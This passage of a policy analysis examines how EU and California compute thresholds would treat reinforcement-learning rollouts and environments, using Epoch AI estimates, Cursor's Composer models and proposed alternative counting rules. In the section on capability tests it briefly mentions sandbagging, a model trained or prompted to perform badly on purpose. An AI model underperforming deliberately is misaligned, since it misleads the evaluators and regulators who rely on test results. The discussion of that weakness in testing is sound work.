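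An outsider would need several figures to apply the different counting rules to a model. These are its number of active parameters, the token counts for pre-training, generated attempts and the learner's passes, and the size and token count of any model used for grading or simulation. None of the public estimates for o1 or o3 uses a full set of these figures. Even estimating R1's compute required an assumption about the average length of an attempt.

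In the worked example, counting rollouts changes the total by a factor of 1.24, and outside estimates are too rough to detect a difference that small. Even the most reliable category in Epoch AI's database allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, and the "speculative" category allows for a factor of about 31. Epoch AI's figure of 4×10^25 FLOP for o1 is speculative and assumes that post-training used little compute.

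## Which models and developers move in or out of scope?

Counting rollouts changes a model's legal status only if its total is already close to a threshold. The table shows how close it must be, assuming that reinforcement learning (RL) consists only of rollouts and learning. The "learner-only total" includes pre-training but excludes rollouts.

| RL share of all training compute | Tokens generated per token trained on | Lowest learner-only total that crosses 10^25 once rollouts count |
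|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 9.5×10^24 |
| 20% | 10 | 8.5×10^24 |
| 50% | 1 | 8.8×10^24 |
| 50% | 10 | 6.2×10^24 |

For the 10^26 threshold, the figures in the last column are ten times higher.

### Models near 10^25

Epoch AI lists 33 models, released or announced up to mid-2025, that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It lists another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but can't rule out. Many of those 22 are included only because Epoch lacks information about how their developers trained them, so they shouldn't be read as a count of models that RL could move above the threshold.

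Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0×10^25 and 1.2×10^25, including Inflection-2, the first Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. A narrower counting rule could in principle take these models out of scope, but leaving out RL rollouts would hardly change the totals for most of them, because they date from 2023 and early 2024, before large RL runs were common. The list gives no compute estimate for the reasoning models o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI includes them because their developers probably built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it places above the threshold.

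The rule matters more for a model somewhat below the threshold that then undergoes a lot of RL. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, took about 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train. If nine in ten generated tokens were discarded, a developer would have to generate about 11 trillion tokens and train on 1.1 trillion of them to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. If only the learner's compute counted, the total would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP.

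Outside estimates are too rough to identify such cases. Only nine of the 33 estimates are in Epoch AI's "high-precision" category. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its tests this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B it gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the true figure, which put the model above the threshold when it was actually below. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores may relate to training compute differently, so the models with the most RL are the hardest to place above or below the threshold.

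### Models near 10^26

Only two models on the same list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI's probable range for it, 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, includes the threshold. The next highest is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4×10^25, which would need 56% more compute to cross the threshold.

GPT-5 may be a better example of a model whose status could depend on the counting rule. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and relied more on post-training. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 is below 10^26, and RL makes up a larger share of its training compute than it did for GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much closer to the threshold GPT-5 would be if its rollouts were counted.

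Compute estimates are largely missing for closed models released in 2026 because Epoch AI depends on what developers publish, as it explains in *Data on AI Models*.

### How quickly the number of covered models could grow

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses trends in spending, chip performance and the number of models released to give three scenarios for the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP.

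| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and more developers compete | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast doesn't test different counting rules, but it can be used to estimate roughly how much they matter. In the median scenario, the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. In the second row of the first table, counting rollouts adds 18% to the total, which is equal to about six weeks of growth at that rate. In the last row, it adds 63%, or nearly four months of growth. For a developer at the frontier, then, the main effect of counting rollouts is that its models cross a fixed threshold sooner.

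Epoch AI's forecast doesn't count post-trained versions separately. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base. This keeps the count manageable but leaves out many of the models whose status depends on how a law treats RL. The forecast also covers only notable models, which matters most at low thresholds. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI considered 156 of them notable.

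Erben and colleagues think a regulator should cover fewer models than this. They consider compute thresholds most useful for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 captures too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. On Epoch AI's median forecast, even 10^26 would capture more than 20 models by the start of 2027. Raising the threshold tenfold would still change the EU's coverage far more than leaving rollouts out of the compute count, which wouldn't affect whether most models on the 2025 list are covered.

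### Large and small developers

A developer with several models far above a threshold stays covered under any counting rule. The rule may still affect its smaller models, since the EU's systemic-risk duties apply model by model. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 FLOP because they are small. A very large amount of RL could push a successor to one of them above that threshold. For example, pre-training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP. If RL training discarded nine in ten of the tokens the model generated, the model would have to generate about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

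A smaller developer whose best model is just below the threshold has more at stake, because counting rollouts may subject it to the EU's systemic-risk duties for the first time. The 10^25 test has no exemption for companies with little revenue.

Most duties in California's SB 53 apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and report to the state on risks from using its models internally. A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

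In California, the counting rule therefore matters most to a company with high revenue whose largest model was trained with slightly under 10^26 operations. A well-funded start-up with low revenue would take on only the lighter duties if counting its rollouts put it over the threshold. Few companies are likely to be in that position, because a training run of this size costs so much.

### Companies that train someone else's model

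A downstream modifier is a company that further trains a model built by another developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose the original model took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold for a modification is 10^24 FLOP. Another company then runs RL on the model, using 6×10^23 FLOP for learning and 2×10^24 FLOP for rollouts. The company is below the threshold if only the learning compute counts, but it becomes a provider if rollouts count too, because the total is then 2.6×10^24 FLOP.

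The lower count probably applies under the Commission's definitions. The original and modified models together took 5.6×10^24 FLOP, so neither meets the 10^25 test. The narrow definition of training compute therefore applies, and it probably excludes rollouts. This means the company could use almost as much compute as the original developer without becoming a provider under the indicative test. That test isn't conclusive, so the Commission could still consider how much the model had changed.

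#### Odd results near 10^25

If the original model already has systemic risk, the cumulative definition presumably applies to the modification as well, and rollouts count. This can produce odd results. Take an RL run with 1.5×10^24 FLOP of learning and 2.4×10^24 of rollouts:

| Original model | One-third line | Compute that counts | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 2×10^24 | 1.5×10^24, if rollouts are excluded | No |
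| 1.1×10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 3.7×10^24 | 3.9×10^24 | Yes |

The run is much larger relative to the smaller model, yet only the company that modified the larger one crosses the line.

The rules also leave a gap when a modified model exceeds 10^25 FLOP but neither company reaches a threshold by itself. If the original developer used 9×10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2×10^24, the modified model's total is 1.1×10^25, because the compute behind inherited weights counts. But the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so the second company isn't a provider under the indicative test, and the first company's own model is still below 10^25. The Commission could treat the second company as a provider on the ground that it significantly changed the systemic risk, but the guidelines don't address this case.

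#### When the modifier doesn't know the original total

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines set the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original model's compute. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The second figure is very low. In the example with an original model of 3×10^24 FLOP, a company that couldn't estimate the original model's compute would exceed the threshold on its learner compute alone, whether or not its rollouts counted. Publishing a model's size and number of training tokens lets a modifier make that estimate, which can keep it from becoming a provider.

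The European Commission made the usual test relative because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Compute for learning and rollouts does scale with the number of active parameters, but compute for the environment doesn't. A simulated customer uses the same compute whether the model in training is large or small, so counting environments would most affect companies that modify small models.

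#### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties if the model has no systemic risk. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need cover only the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

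The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the one-third test at the time, and that the rule was mainly for the future. Within a year, one company said it had gone far beyond a third.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pre-training on mostly code, then ran RL on a large set of programming tasks. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot called this "high-compute RL training" and said that Cursor used a hosted RL platform from Fireworks.

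Using a host doesn't necessarily change who counts as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the model's weights may be an important factor.

The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final Composer 2 model came from the base. Composer 2.5 uses the same base, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the share of compute from additional training and RL at 85%.

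If these shares refer to operations, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base model's training for Composer 2 and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5, which is nine and 17 times the one-third threshold. Both models would probably stay above the threshold if rollouts were left out. Even if all of Cursor's training was RL, learner compute would fall below the threshold only if Cursor generated more than 24 tokens for every token it trained on for Composer 2, and more than 48 for Composer 2.5.

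However, Cursor hasn't said whether "compute" means operations, chip-hours or money. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the ratio of RL to pre-training was about 12 times as high in chip-hours as in operations. If Cursor meant chip-hours and the same gap applied, Composer 2's additional training would come to about a quarter of the base model's operations, which is below the threshold. The gap is probably smaller for Cursor, because its additional training included continued pre-training, which uses chips more efficiently than RL does.

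#### Are the Composer models near 10^25?

The cumulative total is more sensitive to the counting rule. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model behind K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 3×10^24 FLOP. The table combines this figure with Cursor's shares, assuming that the shares refer to operations and that all of Cursor's training was RL.

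| What counts | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base and learner, if Cursor trained on one token in ten | 5×10^24 | 7×10^24 |
| Base and learner, if Cursor trained on every token | 9.8×10^24 | 1.6×10^25 |
| Base, learner and rollouts | 1.2×10^25 | 2×10^25 |

On these numbers, Composer 2 is above the EU's threshold only if rollouts count, and the Commission's cumulative rule counts them. The middle row is probably closer to Cursor's practice than the top row, because Cursor trains on several attempts at each task and keeps even those that exceed the maximum length.

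The base figure may be too low, though, because it leaves out the training that turned K2 into K2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a weak source, describes a Cursor chart that attributes 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to K2's original training and another 7.5% to that later training. If that is right, every figure in the table doubles and both models reach 10^25 on every row, though Composer 2 barely reaches it on the first. Without better data on the base model, an outsider therefore can't tell whether Composer 2's status depends on the counting rule. Cursor could also argue that a specialised coding model isn't general-purpose, but the guidelines treat code as text, and Composer also plans work and answers questions.

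Cursor leaves the modifier category with its next model. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the company was training the model from scratch, with 10 to 20 times as much compute as its earlier models. Ten times the table's full figure for Composer 2.5 would be 2×10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold. Cursor would probably also meet California's revenue test, because its annualised revenue reportedly exceeded $2 billion by May 2026 and SpaceX, which has since bought the company, would count as an affiliate.

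### What happens if the count gives the wrong answer?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a model with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as size, benchmark results and number of users. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months.

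The provider of a model that stays below the threshold because its rollouts aren't counted can still end up with the same duties if the Commission designates the model. But designation comes later than notification, and the Commission must first notice the model and gather evidence. A provider that should have notified the Commission and didn't is in a worse position, because its duties began when the model met the condition.

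A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that the model is among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Because the standard changes with the technology, a model that was among the most advanced one year may not be the next. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

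A company like Cursor, which advertises scores close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, would probably find rebuttal difficult.

SB 53 has neither procedure. A developer below 10^26 operations is outside the law however capable its model is, and one above the threshold can't seek an exemption by arguing that its model is ordinary. A counting error therefore has more lasting consequences in California, although the revenue test limits how much an overcount can burden a small company.

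### Do developers move compute to where it doesn't count?

Any rule that excludes some kind of compute gives a developer near the threshold a reason to use more of that kind. Under a learner-only rule, the developer could generate more attempts and train on fewer of them. A developer could also use less compute for training and let the released model reason longer over each answer, since none of these thresholds counts ordinary use after release.

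One company could also pre-train a model to just under 10^25 FLOP and leave the RL to another. The guidelines prevent this if the second company does the training on the provider's behalf, because that training still counts toward the provider's model, but not if the second company is independent.

The incentive to shift compute into uncounted work is probably weak for most developers. Generating ten times as many attempts is expensive, and a company with other models far above the threshold gains little by keeping one below it. Erben and colleagues also point out that a developer that cuts its training compute usually gets a weaker model. Shifting compute instead avoids this only if the uncounted work is nearly as useful as the work it replaces.

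There is no public evidence that any developer has moved compute to stay below a threshold. Some developers do a lot of work in categories that are hard to count, but they have ordinary reasons. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. Cursor also trains on real customers' sessions, which the Commission's annex doesn't address, and releases improved versions several times a day. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run partly to market pressure to release the model quickly, so that run isn't evidence of avoidance either.

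An unusually large number of models just below a threshold could be a sign of avoidance, and economists look for the same pattern in incomes just below a tax bracket. Public data are too imprecise for this test, because a typical error of a factor of two would hide any cluster. The AI Office could run a better test using the compute totals that providers document for models below 10^25, but only if it asked for them and the providers had all counted rollouts the same way.

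## What other counting rules have been proposed?

Most of the rules described so far add up a model's training compute into one total. The alternatives change what goes into that total, how its parts are weighted or where the threshold lies, and some use something other than compute. A good rule should track what a model can do and use figures developers can measure. It should be hard to avoid by moving compute out of the count and keep working as training methods change. The ratings below are rough, and the last column covers the compute used to run a reinforcement learning (RL) environment.

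| Option | Tracks capability | Measurable | Hard to avoid | Lasting | Running the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by default, waive tracking below 20% | Fairly well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Count the learner only | Poorly if developers discard many attempts | Easily | No | No | Left out |
| Separate total for RL | Better than one sum | Yes, from logs | Partly | While RL is a distinct stage | Needs its own line |
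| Weight RL more heavily | Uncertain | Yes, but errors grow | No | No | No rule |
| Raise the EU threshold to 10^26 | Depends on the count | As now | As now | With regular updates | No change |
| Capability tests | Directly | Only after training | Partly | With new tests | Irrelevant |
| Developer's size or spending | Loosely | Revenue easily, training cost less so | Mostly | Mostly | Included if spending on it counts |

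### Count by default, but waive the small items

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose counting any compute that meets their inclusion tests, without requiring developers to track minor items. A developer could instead certify that the items it hasn't listed separately use less than 20% of training compute in total. If a regulator was concerned about one of those items, it could request the figures, and that compute would then count.

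The case for counting by default is that a general rule covers new training methods without an amendment. The 20% figure comes from measurement error. The two standard estimates of a training run's compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so their geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one, which Erben and colleagues rounded up to 20%. They see little point in tracking items smaller than the error when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

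But omitting items always lowers the total, whereas an estimation error can raise or lower it. It is unclear whether a developer would still add a rough figure for the waived items. If it left them out, it could use almost 1.25×10^25 FLOP and report less than 10^25. With the European Commission's 30% margin of error as well, the true figure could be about 1.6×10^25. The simplest fix is to include the rough figure, which the developer needs anyway to certify that the waived items are below 20% of the total.

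A waiver based on size could also leave out the training that improves a model most. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved a great deal through RL that used roughly 0.3% as many operations as pre-training. The regulator's right to ask for figures partly answers this objection, but the regulator has to know which technique to ask about.

The study doesn't specify how the waiver applies to environments. In the worked example, rollouts account for 16% of the 1.24×10^25 FLOP total, and the language model that acts as the environment accounts for another 16%. If the regulator applies the 20% limit to all waived items together, the developer could waive either one but not both, and the total would still be 1.04×10^25 FLOP. The waiver would then leave limited room for avoidance.

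### Count only the learner

The closest official version of this rule is the Commission's narrow definition for its 10^23 threshold, which probably excludes rollouts. OpenAI's estimate for OpenAI Five is the closest precedent in research.

The best argument for a learner-only count is that it can be compared with earlier figures, which was also OpenAI's reason. Nearly all the compute used to train older language models was learner compute, so the figure would mean much the same for a 2022 model as for a 2026 one. A learner-only count is also easy to calculate, because the developer doesn't need to log discarded attempts or find out the size of a rented model.

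The problem with counting learner compute is that it can fall while the model gets better. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times. The performance the model could eventually reach rose when the learner ignored problems on which all 16 attempts had scored the same. A developer that skips the learner's passes over such attempts therefore gets a better model and a lower count.

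The share of compute used for rollouts varies widely between runs, so a lower threshold would not reliably make up for leaving them out. The rule also encourages developers to generate more rollouts and train on fewer.

### Keep a separate total for RL

Wilhelm and Kao recommend that research papers on RL report total compute and how it was divided among model size, generating attempts, learning and feedback. A law could require a similar itemised declaration. It could also add a second threshold for RL, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 did for fine-tuning.

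With separate totals for pre-training and RL, a regulator doesn't have to decide how many pre-training operations one RL operation is worth. The totals also stay comparable with older figures, which usually covered only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

A separate RL threshold would require the law to distinguish RL from other training, and some methods already blur that boundary. Replacing one combined threshold with two can also let developers use more compute. With limits of 10^26 for pre-training and 3×10^25 for RL, a developer could use almost 1.3×10^26 in total without crossing either. Keeping the combined threshold and adding the RL threshold as an extra trigger would prevent this. The RL threshold would still be difficult to set, because few developers publish how much RL compute they use.

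Wilhelm and Kao's breakdown does not include the compute used to run the environment. This makes little difference for their mathematics problems, but a law would need to list that compute separately for simulated customers and other large environments.

### Does RL deserve a higher weight?

In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that RL for reasoning improves a model more per operation than pre-training does, so a single sum wrongly counts operations from both as equal. Its main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had further reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch AI believes the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training, and that using that compute for more pre-training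 would hardly have changed the scores.

A weighted sum would be the most direct response, though Epoch AI doesn't propose a weight. For a hypothetical model with 8×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 5×10^23 FLOP of RL, an ordinary sum gives 8.5×10^24 FLOP. Counting each RL operation five times would give 1.05×10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The o1-high model also uses more compute to produce each answer, so its better results don't come from training alone. It isn't certain that GPT-4o was its base model. Epoch AI's claim about further pre-training is a judgement, since nobody outside OpenAI could run the experiment to test it. Mathematics and science questions also have answers that a program can check, and RL works best on questions of that kind.

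#### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on large RL runs. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, including 100,000 for a single run, and tested the models on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run closely predicted the second half.

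The curve is a problem for any fixed weight, because a weight that was right early in the run would be far too high by the end. In one of their comparisons, B was about 2, which means the model has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. The last step uses twice as much compute as the one before but adds less than half the gain.

More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer also raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. The value of an RL operation therefore depends on the method and the base model as well as on how much RL the model has already had. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and didn't vary pre-training, so their results can't show whether an operation of RL is worth more than one of pre-training.

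More recent work suggests that gains from reinforcement learning are less predictable outside the subject a model was trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second version that also trained on code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted the later results well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning. When they trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, its scores on many other tasks moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's.

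#### A direct comparison in chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tests Epoch AI's argument most directly, measuring both pre-training and RL in FLOP. The researchers pre-trained small language models on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. The optimal share of compute for RL grew with the total compute budget.

This result is for puzzles solved on the first try. When each model had 16 tries, the larger models gained almost nothing from RL, and extra compute often helped more when used for pre-training. The right weight for RL therefore depends on which measure of capability is most relevant to the law's purpose. First-try success matters for an agent that works alone, but success over many tries matters for misuse, because a person can ask the model repeatedly.

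There is also an economic reason to expect RL's advantage to shrink. A developer that wants the best model for its money will move spending from pre-training to RL until an extra dollar improves the model equally in either. RL may have looked so productive in o1 because developers had done so little of it before. RL could keep some advantage per operation, because chips usually run at lower utilisation during RL, which makes each operation more expensive. If an RL operation costs three times as much as a pre-training operation, the developer will stop moving money to RL when an extra RL operation improves the model about three times as much.

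Researchers disagree about whether RL's optimal share of compute keeps growing as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the share first rises and then falls, and pre-training always gets the most compute. The experiments also used far less compute than the legal thresholds. Pre-training in the chess study took at most 6.5×10^19 FLOP, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used at most 10^18 FLOP to train game-playing agents.

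Epoch AI is probably right that adding RL and pre-training compute together treats unlike things as equal, but these studies give no basis for a fixed weight on RL. A weight would also multiply measurement errors. With a weight of five, the two estimates of R1-Zero's RL compute, 20% and 0.3% of pre-training compute, would become 100% and 1.5%. Developers would also gain five times as much from labeling RL as something else.

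It isn't clear whether an environment's compute should get the same weight as the rest of the RL run. In the worked example, a weight of five would count the simulated environment's 2×10^24 FLOP as 10^25, enough to reach the EU threshold by itself. Epoch AI notes that current rules don't neatly cover the compute used when models write environments, such as those for Kimi K2, but it doesn't suggest how to count the compute used to run an environment.

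### Raise the EU threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues argue for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP partly because a regulator can assess only a limited number of models. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and no regulator could properly assess them all at the upper end of that range. They accept that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover more than frontier models.

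If the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, it would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also offer the option of setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been 4.6×10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

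A threshold that moves with the largest known compute total would be less sensitive to how the law counts RL. If every developer counted its rollouts, that total would rise, and so would the threshold. A model's status would change only if rollouts made up a different share of its compute than of the largest model's. But developers would find it harder to plan, and leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose.

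The main objection to 10^26 is that it would exempt models that gained dangerous abilities from a modest amount of RL. Erben and colleagues recognise a more general version of this problem. If developers keep improving an existing base model with post-training that uses little compute, compute thresholds would stop working as an early warning. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, but they relied on the early, much higher estimate of DeepSeek-R1's post-training compute, so the risk may be more serious than they thought. They reply that the Commission can still designate a capable model below the threshold.

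Raising the threshold to 10^26 wouldn't settle what to count, because developers close to it would face the same questions about rollouts and environments that those close to 10^25 face now.

### Test capabilities instead

In a 2024 critique that Erben and colleagues answer, the researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Testing capability directly avoids that problem. A test can detect useful skills that a model learned from a simulated customer, and nobody has to calculate how much compute the simulation used. Epoch AI recommends combining compute thresholds with automated benchmarks and testing by experts.

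Tests have weaknesses too. A developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the model that evaluators test may differ from the one that customers use. Scores also depend on the set-up. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 does much better when it can use tools, so a legal test would have to specify which tools the model gets and how long it may think. And once a model scores 95% on a test, as o1-high did in mathematics, the test leaves little room to recognise a better one.

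Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score and standardising the prompts. This would make the results harder to manipulate, but they would still be available only after training. A law could therefore keep compute as a first filter and use tests to decide which of the models it selects need stricter rules.

### Use the developer's size or spending

Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations rather than individual models, which would avoid arguments over what counts as training compute. If the test were revenue, a company couldn't lower its figure by relabelling its rollouts, and accountants already check that figure. California uses revenue alongside compute. Google DeepMind staff helped write the article, and their company would be covered by almost any test of size.

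Revenue alone would be a poor guide to risk. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could train one of the most capable models and stay below the limit, while a large retailer with a small model could exceed it. Spending on training is closer to what the law is meant to measure, and it would automatically include the cost of code sandboxes and rented simulators.

Erben and colleagues think a threshold based on training cost is feasible but see little advantage in it. They put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. Each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, so the same $7 million would buy about 2.5×10^25 FLOP three years later. There is also no standard for whether to include salaries and failed experiments in the cost.

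A threshold based on a company's total spending on computing for research and development would avoid some of these disputes, because it would include discarded attempts, abandoned runs and every kind of environment. But it would identify a company rather than a model, so the regulator would still need a way to choose which of the company's models to examine.
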